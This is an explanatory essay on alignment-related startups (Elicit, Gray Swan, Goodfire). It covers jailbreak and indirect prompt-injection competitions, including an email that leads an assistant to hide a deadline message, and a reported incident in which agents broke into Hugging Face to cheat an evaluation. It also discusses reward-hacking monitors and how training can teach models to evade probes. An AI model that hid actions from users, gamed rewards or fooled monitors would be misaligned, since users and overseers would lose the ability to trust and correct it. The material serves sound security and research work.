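By then Ought had moved from forecasting tools to Elicit. Language models could now do many of the small tasks that had needed human volunteers. Ought says on its *Elicit* page that it started with literature reviews because researchers most wanted help with them and the field already had established methods for combining studies. A user could ask a question, choose the relevant papers from the results, and have Elicit find the papers they cite and later papers that cite them. An OECD chapter compares this to the way many researchers already search by hand.

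In April 2022, Ought's founders restated their research idea as a design principle in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. An outcome-based system learns from final results, while a process-based system works through steps that people can understand and supervise. For example, a developer could train an AI business adviser on later profits, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged sensible beforehand. Ought preferred the process-based approach, partly because many important questions, such as long-range forecasts, have no result to learn from for years.

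*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought applied this to Elicit. Elicit answered a question about a paper in two steps. A small model ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and a larger model, rented from OpenAI, wrote an answer from the top-ranked one. Reppert and colleagues compared the answers with correct ones, used a tool called ICE to inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and fixed the step that had failed.

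One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo, an inactive treatment given for comparison. Elicit got 14 of 48 trials wrong, each time by missing a placebo. The records showed that the first step had failed to pick out the clearest passage. The team had the model check every paragraph and then combined the results. They also had it list each trial's groups and look for a placebo group, as a human reader would, but the records showed that this contributed almost nothing. On other tasks, the program improved when it used several paragraphs and was given examples of good answers.

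| Task | Answers tested | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The team measured these gains on test papers it had set aside, but some of the tests were small, and a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task. The search scored only 10% on the second, so the more elaborate program was still useful for describing what it had found.

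The larger ambition did not enter the product in this form. In the 2018 plan, people who did not know the answer to a question would supervise the work of answering it by checking the parts. In the Elicit experiments, the supervisor was the developer, who always had the correct answer. The experiments show that visible steps make a program easier to debug, which is useful to any software company, but they do not test whether the steps help people judge answers they could not otherwise check. The developer also chose nearly all the steps in advance, whereas Ought's volunteers could split a question as they went. Each step still relied on a language model whose internal reasoning nobody could inspect.

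Some smaller design choices also reflected Ought's interest in good reasoning. James Brady, who worked on Elicit, said that it looked for papers that disagreed with the conclusions of the one a user had opened, and that it did not favour papers for being highly cited. Accuracy was still a problem, and in a comment on Ought's *The plan for Elicit*, one of the developers put misrepresentations at about 10% and called this "obviously still unacceptable".

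### How a charity sells its research to a company

In 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which became a separate public benefit corporation. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, which raised $9 million. Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding* names the venture firm Fifty Years as the lead investor. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years.

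A charity in the United States cannot simply give its work to departing staff. It is exempt from income tax because it serves a public purpose, so if it sells assets, it must receive at least their fair market value, according to *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions* (Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah, 2025). Otherwise the buyer's owners would profit privately from something that donors and taxpayers had supported.

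Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent valuer puts a charity's software at $3 million. If former staff set up a company that buys the software for $1 million, the charity loses $2 million in value to the company's shareholders, who probably include those staff. A new company may not have $3 million in cash, but it can pay in shares. If investors have just bought in at a $20 million valuation, the charity should receive 15% of the company.

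The people who know the software best are often those leaving, and they benefit from a low price. Santos and colleagues therefore advise the charity to leave the decision to directors who will neither join the company nor have a financial interest in it. State attorneys general, who protect charitable assets, may also have to approve the sale. When a charity keeps shares, the lawyers recommend making the buyer a public benefit corporation with a purpose close to the charity's own. They add that this can soften public criticism, so the legal form alone is weak evidence that a company will keep to its mission.

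Ought's account fits this pattern. Its board had three members, the researchers Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, none of whom had a conflict of interest in the new company. They consulted nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation before approving the sale. Evans and Christiano had been involved in Ought's research since at least 2018, so they understood what they were selling. The board did not disclose the valuation or the size of Ought's stake in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge the price. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, later made a similar transaction.

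Ought was paid in Elicit shares, so the charity's future depends on the company's. Ought said that it might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Until then, it can use the shares to pay researchers only if somebody buys them, and most of the people who knew the work are at Elicit. The sale kept the group and its tacit knowledge together, but it left no independent team to continue the experiments on human judges.

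### Elicit's growth since the separation

In its next funding announcement, Elicit reported raising $22 million at a $100 million valuation and said more than 400,000 researchers used the product every month. Its customers included a company that looks for studies in its field and a consulting firm that advises governments and businesses. Elicit planned to expand beyond academic research into decision-making across many industries.

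Simplify, a jobs site, dates that round to February 2025. It also reports that Elicit now claims five million users and promoted new versions for teams and large organisations in August 2026. The five million may include everyone who ever signed up, so it should not be compared with the monthly figure.

None of these numbers measures accuracy. The funding announcement gives no error rate, and the results that Reppert and colleagues published in 2023 came from much older models, so a customer cannot use them to judge how often the current product is wrong. The announcement does not mention alignment research either, but funding announcements are a poor guide to whether a company still publishes any.

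### Whether a research assistant serves alignment

In 2022 Ought argued that supervising the reasoning process was better for open-ended questions in the short run and for alignment in the long run. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to overtake process supervision unless developers had better tools for it. If Elicit succeeded, Ought would have a reason to build those tools, and the product might persuade other developers that process supervision could compete. The founders had not presented Elicit as a way to pay for alignment research.

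Other developers took an interest in the idea, but there is little sign that Elicit was the reason. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, although OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. Researchers have also continued to develop the theory. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post but got the idea mainly from Christiano. A January 2025 update says the idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". DeepSeek, however, trained its reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers, which is close to what Ought had hoped to prevent.

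Elicit could plausibly also help more directly, by improving how people reason about AI and other difficult subjects. But a general research assistant helps people who make AI more capable as well as people who make it safer. The number of people using it also does not show whether their conclusions became more accurate.

These are good reasons to regard Elicit as an ordinary productivity tool. Most of its customers presumably pay to save time and would have little reason to object if a single model replaced its visible steps and gave better answers. Literature reviews are a partial exception. Reviewers have to explain why they included each study and where each figure came from, so they need some of the transparency that Ought wanted for alignment. The planned move into business and policy decisions would bring Elicit closer to Ought's original problem, because it would take years to check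 many of the answers.

Elicit is also well placed to repeat the experiment that Ought left unfinished. It could ask people without medical training to accept or reject its conclusions about trials that experts had already assessed. Some participants would see every step, and others only the final answer. If those who saw the steps caught more of the wrong conclusions, that would directly support the founders' claim.

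## Gray Swan: from a university robustness laboratory to a security company

Gray Swan has stayed closer to its founders' research than Elicit did, because its customers pay to learn how their AI systems fail under attack and to prevent those failures. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, had studied such failures for years before starting the company. In 2023 they and their student Andy Zou showed that an automated method could bypass the safety training of large language models. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in a regional edition of Forbes, dates Gray Swan's founding to the same year and attributes its early foothold among frontier developers to the founders' record of breaking models.

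The research moved from Carnegie Mellon to Gray Swan without anyone having to leave the university. The company's best-known paper lists Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter at both institutions, with Kolter as an adviser to the company. Their tacit knowledge was therefore available to both. The arrangement also meant that people with a stake in the company ran the first tests of its method.

### Circuit breakers

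Robustness means that a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can still produce harmful text if an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models that could not easily finish such text once they had started it.

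A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as representations, and works out its answer from them. The researchers assembled one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations. They ran both sets through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original, then compared the representations. For the harmful answers, the training reduced

loss = max(0, cos(original, new))

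The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the original model produced (3, 4). If the model in training produces (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the rest of the model no longer receives the state from which it would have continued the harmful answer. For ordinary conversations, the training reduced the distance between the old and new representations to keep the model working normally. The researchers initially put all the weight on disruption, then gradually shifted to weighting both aims equally.

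The method acts on the answer, so the researchers did not need examples of every attack that might produce it. They tested two open-weights models under ten conditions, nine of them attacks. On average, Meta's Llama 3 complied with 38.1% of harmful requests before the training and 3.8% after it. Its score on a conversation test hardly changed. For comparison, they tested a version of the second model, Mistral 7B, whose developers had trained it against one attack. That version still complied with 31.7% of harmful requests, and its conversation score was about a fifth lower than the ordinary version's.

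They also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping the answer whenever a probe detected a harmful internal state. Across five of the conditions, this reduced Llama 3's average from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test did not know about the probe, so it may do worse in practice.

In a test built from real users' requests, Llama 3 needlessly refused 2.2% of them before circuit-breaker training and 6.2% after it, so Zou and colleagues' claim that circuit breakers did not sacrifice usefulness needs a qualification. A company serving the general public might well notice the increase. Protection also depended on how closely the training examples resembled the harm being tested. The paper covered only single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer.

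Gray Swan released its code and trained models, which made independent tests much easier. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found that the original paper had overestimated robustness under its most demanding condition, and that models without circuit breakers had the same weakness. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports results in which the better of two defences depended on how the attack was configured. Circuit breakers let through 2% of attacks in one configuration and 12% in another, while a rival defence let through 20% in the first and 2% in the second.

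*D-Judge* (2026) extends the tests to multi-turn conversations, and *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a test with 100 attack prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, ten conditions | Llama 3 | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Zou and colleagues, ten conditions | Mistral | 76.7% | 9.8% |
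| *D-Judge*, five multi-turn attacks | Llama 3 | 45.6% | 17.0% |
| *From Detection to Refusal*, 100 prompts | Llama 3 | 16% | 35% |
| *From Detection to Refusal*, 100 prompts | Mistral | 56% | 26% |

The increase for Llama 3 is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reported a fall from 44.5% to 2.5% for the same type of attack. The two tests used different automatic graders, which may explain part of the gap. Both 2026 papers also promote their own defences. Even so, circuit breakers reduced successful attacks in most of these comparisons, though usually by less than the first results suggested. They also worked better in combination. In the multi-turn test, the attack success rate was 3.0% with both defences, compared with 10.7% with the other defence alone.

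### What customers buy

A company that rents its model through an API cannot install circuit breakers, because the method changes the model's parameters. Gray Swan sells such companies a filter called Cygnal, which checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that breaks the company's rules. For example, an insurer could forbid its assistant from discussing one customer's claim with another customer.

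In 2024, Zou and colleagues called filters of this general kind cumbersome, resource-intensive and often still vulnerable to attack. Gray Swan probably sells one anyway because it suits almost any customer, whichever model they use. The company may also have found ways to improve filters. In its funding announcement, Gray Swan claims that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products, but gives no measurements and does not mention circuit breakers.

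The second product, Shade, is an automated red-teamer. It attacks a customer's model or agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or editing code) before release and can do so again whenever the customer changes the software. Buyers have little independent evidence for comparing such testers. *GreyZone* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, with ten applications and 46 attack scenarios, but its published case studies cover only Promptfoo, another vendor's tool.

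Gray Swan also runs Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. Arena had more than 15,000 participants in May 2026, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* now reports over 23,000.

The founders needed people who knew how to sell to large companies. In January 2026 Gray Swan announced that it had hired Rob Jenks, an executive from the cybersecurity company Tanium, as chief strategy officer. Jenks had earlier worked at C3.ai, where Kolter was once chief data scientist.

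This work deals mainly with outsiders who attack a system, but alignment researchers also worry about models that pursue the wrong goal without being attacked. Zou and colleagues suggested that circuit breakers might reduce dishonesty or power-seeking if developers changed the training examples, but did not test this. The commercial products have remained focused on security, which is easier to sell because companies already pay to prevent leaks and fraud.

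### Competitions as a route for knowledge

Skilled attackers often cannot explain fully why an attempt works. A competition avoids this difficulty by recording what they do, including their failures.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant that must not disclose another patient's records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, but the company also had to build the settings and run the models. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and experts from the UK institute reviewed appeals that needed closer attention.

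Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when participants hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as a document or web page, and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. The difference matters to any startup whose agent reads its customers' email. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts.

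A later competition focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most settings, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one case, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

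Even at the lower rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need only about 139 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. At 8.5%, eight would be enough. These figures are rough because participants differed in skill and some settings were easier than others. Dziemian and colleagues also gave participants more information than most real attackers would have, such as the earlier conversation and the exact action to bring about. They regard their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message.

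About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The second competition used only the more effective type of attack but usually required concealment as well, so the similar rates don't show that models had made no progress.

A small startup learns much less from the competition than OpenAI does, unless it becomes a Gray Swan customer. Dziemian and colleagues gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weights models, and gave the full data to the UK institute and its US counterpart. They published the testing software and 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a public collection of working attacks would help criminals and let developers train models to pass the test.

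Gray Swan learns the most from the competitions. It uses the recorded attacks to train both Shade and Cygnal, and turns some of them into benchmarks that frontier developers run before releasing their models. When those developers cite the results, they help Gray Swan attract business customers, whose money can pay for more competitions. Participants earn comparatively little. Forbes describes a security engineer at a games company who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and made $10,000.

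This arrangement gives Gray Swan an advantage over a vendor that has to invent its own attacks. It also makes the company's benchmarks a poor way to judge Cygnal, because a filter trained on Arena attacks should do well on a test made from them. A customer would learn more by testing Cygnal on attacks that someone else collected.

### Funding, customers and system cards

Gray Swan announced on May 28, 2026 that it had raised $40 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). The venture firms Wing and Madrona co-led the round. Forbes puts the company's valuation after the round at $200 million, which implies that the new investors bought about a fifth of the company.

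Gray Swan has more than 20 customers among frontier developers and other large companies, according to the announcement. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind as users. It also reports that annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters, but does not give the starting figure, so the growth rate doesn't show how large revenue is now.

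Snowflake, a data-storage company, has built Cygnal into its AI platform, so its customers can turn on the filter where they already keep their data. Snowflake's security chief praises Gray Swan in the announcement, but his praise is not an independent review because Snowflake's investment arm took part in the round.

Gray Swan and Madrona both say that 11 recent system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cite Gray Swan. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and the precautions against them. Madrona adds that Gray Swan was the only outside security partner named in the card for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

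Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes co-authored the 2026 competition paper. The paper describes how the developers helped to design the settings and received the data, and cites an Anthropic document as evidence that frontier evaluations have used Shade. This is good evidence that frontier developers use Gray Swan's testing, but it does not show that they use Cygnal to protect their products.

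A citation in a system card is also limited evidence of safety. It shows that a developer used an outside test and was willing to say so publicly, but the developer may not have fixed the problems the test found. Frontier developers regularly use Gray Swan's testing. Business customers may regularly use its filter, but nobody has published a comparison showing that those customers suffer fewer successful attacks.

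### A founder on a customer's board

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he also leads its four-member Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. OpenAI is one of Gray Swan's customers.

Kolter could gain financially if OpenAI spent more on outside testing. If a Gray Swan test cast doubt on an OpenAI model, he would have a role in both the company that reported the problem and the committee deciding how to respond. The 2025 competition also included several unreleased models, and OpenAI's rivals have to trust that what Gray Swan learns about their models will not reach an OpenAI director.

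None of this is evidence that Kolter has acted improperly, and there is a reasonable case for appointing him. Few people understand attacks on AI models as well as he does, and many of those who do also have ties to companies. A committee without this expertise might miss serious problems.

OpenAI disclosed the connection in its notice of the appointment, which described Kolter as chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. Carnegie Mellon University also described him that way. Gray Swan now lists him as a co-founder and its chief scientist, which suggests a larger interest in the company than "adviser" conveys.

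OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware separate some of the roles. Fortune reported that Kolter was to sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of its for-profit company. He can still attend the for-profit board's meetings and receive the information it gets about safety decisions. OpenAI also promised to put safety before financial considerations. These terms protect the committee from commercial pressure within OpenAI, but they do not address a director's interest in a supplier.

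Recusal, in which directors stay out of decisions that affect their interests, would be a more direct safeguard. When Paul Christiano joined the same board in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said that he would recuse himself because of his work as a senior technical adviser. There seems to be no similar public statement about Kolter and Gray Swan, though OpenAI may have a private arrangement.

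Kolter could easily stay out of decisions about buying Gray Swan's services, but staying out of every release decision that relied on the company's tests would be harder, because the committee might lose its chair for much of its most important work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having a second evaluator repeat the most important tests. Kolter could remove the financial interest entirely by selling his stake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the circuit-breakers paper, also helped found Gray Swan and chose to divest in 2024.

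### Selling through a larger company

Robust Intelligence had similar academic origins, but its technology reached customers through a larger company. Yaron Singer, a computer science professor at Harvard, founded it in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, a former student, to test AI models and protect them from attack. Cisco, the network equipment company, announced in August 2024 that it would buy the startup. In January 2025, Cisco introduced AI Defense, which uses Robust Intelligence's technology to test customers' models and filter their inputs and outputs.

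The acquisition removed a delay that many research-based security companies face. A large business may spend months checking a young supplier before letting it read company data, but many such businesses already have contracts with Cisco. Cisco can sell the new product through its existing sales staff and, in some cases, run it on equipment the customer already owns. Gray Swan gets some of the same benefit from its partnership with Snowflake while staying independent, but it has to maintain the partnership and reaches only Snowflake's customers through it.

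In return, Cisco can decide whether the startup's researchers work on attacks that no customer has asked about. Gray Swan's founders can still decide this themselves, though they must now justify their choice to investors who have put in $40 million.

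## Goodfire: selling tools that read the inside of models

Gray Swan could sell to companies that already had security budgets, but interpretability had a much less obvious market when Eric Ho began looking for a way to make AI safer. He had left the recruiting company he co-founded because he worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Late in 2023 he published 11 ideas for companies that could make money while advancing alignment, including red-teaming, auditing, monitoring models in use, and recruiting experts to label training data.

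Interpretability software came near the end of the list. Ho thought it could speed up research and might also appeal to companies that had to explain their models' decisions, perhaps because of future regulation. He expected a company building it to make the software open source and charge for support and security. He noted that the research was still at an early stage.

Ho argued that a venture-backed company could grow faster than a nonprofit that depended on donors. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. To limit mission drift, he advised founders to earn their revenue from work that advances the mission and to register as a public benefit corporation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied that a product meant to subsidise safety research could displace it.

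In 2024 Ho co-founded Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, with Tom McGrath, who had led a research team at Google DeepMind, and Dan Balsam, who became its chief technology officer. Their first product depended on a research method called the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A neural network consists of many units called neurons, which each produce a number as the model reads a text. Researchers had hoped each neuron would represent one concept, but many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

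Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". These combinations can be written as lists of numbers:

cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1), bread = (0, 1, 1)

If the model reads about a cat on a chair, the neurons' values might be (2, 1, 1). No single neuron reveals the subject, but adding the cat and chair lists gives these numbers.

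A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such combinations, called features, from a large number of recorded activations. It gives each feature a strength, then tries to rebuild the original numbers by adding the features together at those strengths. Its training reduces

loss = rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours explanations that use few features. Suppose the autoencoder has also learned a feature for "kitchen", (1, 1, 1), and the neurons show (2, 2, 2). It can rebuild these numbers perfectly with cat, chair and bread at strength 1 each, or with kitchen at strength 2. The strengths add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the training favours kitchen. If the text was really about a cat eating bread on a chair, that answer is wrong. The method works only as far as models really do use a few concepts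 at a time.

The features also come without names, so when Goodfire trained an autoencoder on Llama 3, it used an automated system to label them. Once a feature has a label, an engineer can steer the model by adding more of that feature. Adding bread at strength 3 to the original (2, 1, 1) gives (2, 4, 4), and the model would probably start to mention bread. Goodfire tried many settings and combinations of training data before finding that a collection of real chat conversations gave the best features for chat. A customer who started from the published method would have had to repeat that search.

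### Ember and its withdrawal

Goodfire released Ember in December 2024 so that customers could skip this work. They could send text to one of two Llama models through an API, see which features were active, and turn them up or down. A tool called Auto Steer chose features and strengths based on a short description of the desired behaviour. Goodfire also demonstrated a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. When features associated with a jailbreak became active, the software turned up the model's refusal feature.

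In another demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial texts using three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The classifier was right 75% of the time. A customer could see why it gave each answer, which is harder with an ordinary language model, but would also want to know how accurate a simpler classifier is on the same texts.

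Ember required access to a model's internal activations, so it could not help startups whose products ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Goodfire named Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and two organisations that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as early users. Despite this narrow group of users, Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable.

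Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that sparse autoencoders often did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks. The usual comparison was a linear probe, which learns directly from labelled examples without a dictionary of features. Goodfire acknowledged that the practical value of autoencoder features was still contested and cited three studies, including one whose team announced in the title that it was giving such research lower priority. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Some researchers also warned that common measures of an autoencoder's quality could not reliably show whether its features reflected anything the model had learned.

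Goodfire's best counterexample came from Rakuten, which wanted to detect personal information in its users' messages. The detector had to learn from artificial messages and then work on real ones. Goodfire found that probes built on autoencoder features did this better than the alternatives. It argued that earlier comparisons had used well-labelled data that closely resembled the test cases, which might have made the method look worse than it is. This is one deployment, reported by the supplier, but many other companies also cannot train on their customers' private messages and have to make up examples instead.

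By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn Ember's public interface. In its funding announcement that month, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company offered to take on "a few select design partners" but did not explain the withdrawal. The most likely reason is that a general menu of features solved few problems well enough for customers to pay for it. Rakuten needed a detector designed for its own data, and the research institutes that Goodfire worked with had models of DNA rather than chatbots. Such work requires researchers who can choose a method for each model and notice when it fails. In a partnership, Goodfire provides these researchers along with the software, but it can serve far fewer customers this way.

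Goodfire later put some of that expertise into a product called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* says it combines a workspace for studying and training models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam, describes it as a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. A small company could afford that but would need access to a model's parameters to get much from it. Balsam no longer expects one tool to be enough. He explained that a vision model may represent a rabbit along several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, whereas a simple autoencoder assumes one direction per concept.

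### Fewer hallucinations and a sign of Alzheimer's disease

B Capital led the February 2026 round, which raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire used the announcement to publicise two results.

One concerned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them from a model's activations, and Balsam and McGrath described two uses of it in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The probe's signal steered the model away from errors as it wrote. The probe's score was also part of the reward in further reinforcement learning, so the model earned more for answers that seemed free of hallucinations. Goodfire reports that the number of hallucinations fell by half. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* puts the cost of each intervention at about one-ninetieth that of using another language model as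 a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

Rosa Del Mar (2026), summarizing an interview about the work, names the live correction as a major source of the gain, although the headline result is usually described as an improvement in training. When the probe fired, the system inserted text that prompted the model to check itself before one error led to others. A customer would therefore want the effects of training and live correction reported separately. If, to use invented figures, false statements fell from 100 to 50 and live correction accounted for 30 of the 50 removed, a company that used the trained model without the probe would still have 80 false statements.

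The other result came from a model built by Prima Mente, a company that studies the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Goodfire studied the model's internal computations to find out how it could help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire reported a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease, and called this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering such a model. The funding announcement gives no measure of how accurately the biomarkers identify patients. They are best regarded as a promising hypothesis until researchers test them on new groups of patients, because a model can learn to rely on an accidental difference between the samples from healthy and ill people.

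McGrath had done similar work at DeepMind, where he co-wrote a paper on extracting unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Scientific customers have a clear reason to pay for this work, since their models may contain knowledge that nobody has written down. The work also gives Goodfire's researchers practice on real models. But a better test for Alzheimer's would not make an AI system more likely to do what its users intend, so income from science is only indirect evidence that Goodfire can sell alignment research.

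### What a monitoring customer has to add

Monitoring is closer to the company's original purpose. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanied this behaviour. Their motivation was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

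In October Goodfire began offering monitoring through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Baseten controls the computers that run the model, so a probe there can read activations that a text-only API would hide. The customer does not have to build the monitoring system but does have to decide how to respond to its alarms, which is harder than it looks from a detection rate.

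Suppose a monitor catches 94% of the sessions in which an agent cheats and wrongly flags 8.7% of the honest ones. If the agent cheats in one session in 1,000, then 100,000 sessions include 100 with cheating. The monitor catches 94 of these but also flags about 8,691 of the 99,900 honest sessions, so only about 1% of its 8,785 alarms are real. The insurance startup's probe had the same problem, despite a much lower false-alarm rate.

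The same monitor is far more useful where cheating is common:

| Bad sessions in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 8,691 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 8,613 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 7,830 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 47,000 | 4,350 | 92% |

A developer training an agent on tasks with exploitable tests may be near the bottom of the table. A business whose customers use a finished assistant is probably near the top, and blocking every flagged session would interrupt about one in 11 honest customers.

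Such a business needs a second check. For example, a language model could read each flagged session and pass on only those that look suspicious. If it recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly passed on 1% of the false alarms, staff would receive about 85 real cases and 87 false ones, a total of 172 sessions to read instead of 8,785. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic. The language model would read only about 9% of the traffic. The probe is therefore useful as a first filter that needs little computing, even though it would make a poor alarm on its own.

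The customer also needs labelled examples from its own product. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a 2025 comparison of monitoring methods, found that asking the model was a reasonable approach when computing costs did not matter. Probes could do substantially better, but only with enough training data. The customer can also use its examples to choose a threshold. If one session in 1,000 is bad, making half the alarms real would mean cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to about 0.09% without missing any more cheating. A stricter threshold would normally miss more.

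Finding the missed cases is even harder. In the first example, six bad sessions remain among about 91,000 that the monitor did not flag, so a random check of 1,000 would usually find none. The customer can better estimate the miss rate by planting known examples of cheating and counting how many the monitor catches, as long as the planted examples resemble what real agents do. Somebody has to repeat this test whenever the model or the product changes.

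### The dispute over training on interpretability

In February 2026, McGrath proposed going beyond monitors, which leave the model unchanged, and using interpretability to control what a model learns. He called this approach intentional design. His example in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* was a set of texts containing simple mathematics written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used an autoencoder to break the planned change to the model into features, so that a developer could see both effects and choose to keep only the mathematics.

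Deleting the pirate feature from the update is not enough, because the model learns another way to express the same thing. McGrath said better algorithms existed and summarised their principle as not fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each parameter. He hoped another AI model could eventually make such choices for every training example, guided by written principles.

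Critics objected that interpretability should remain an independent check on a finished model. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops firing, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the developer can't tell which from the probe. For this reason, some people in AI safety call training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", and several were alarmed that Goodfire might sell it to frontier developers.

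McGrath agreed that the simplest version fails. If the training algorithm can work backwards through the probe, the model learns to fool it. In the hallucination work, the model in training wrote an answer, a frozen copy of the model processed the text, and the probe scored the frozen copy's activations. The model in training could raise its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

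This answers part of the objection, but a model that cannot hide its activations from the probe can still learn to write false statements that the probe does not detect. McGrath's broader proposal was to use one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer can run a slow and thorough examination once before release. He acknowledged that such solutions were hypothetical, and that the most successful tools shared assumptions about how models represent concepts. Training that defeated one of them might therefore defeat several.

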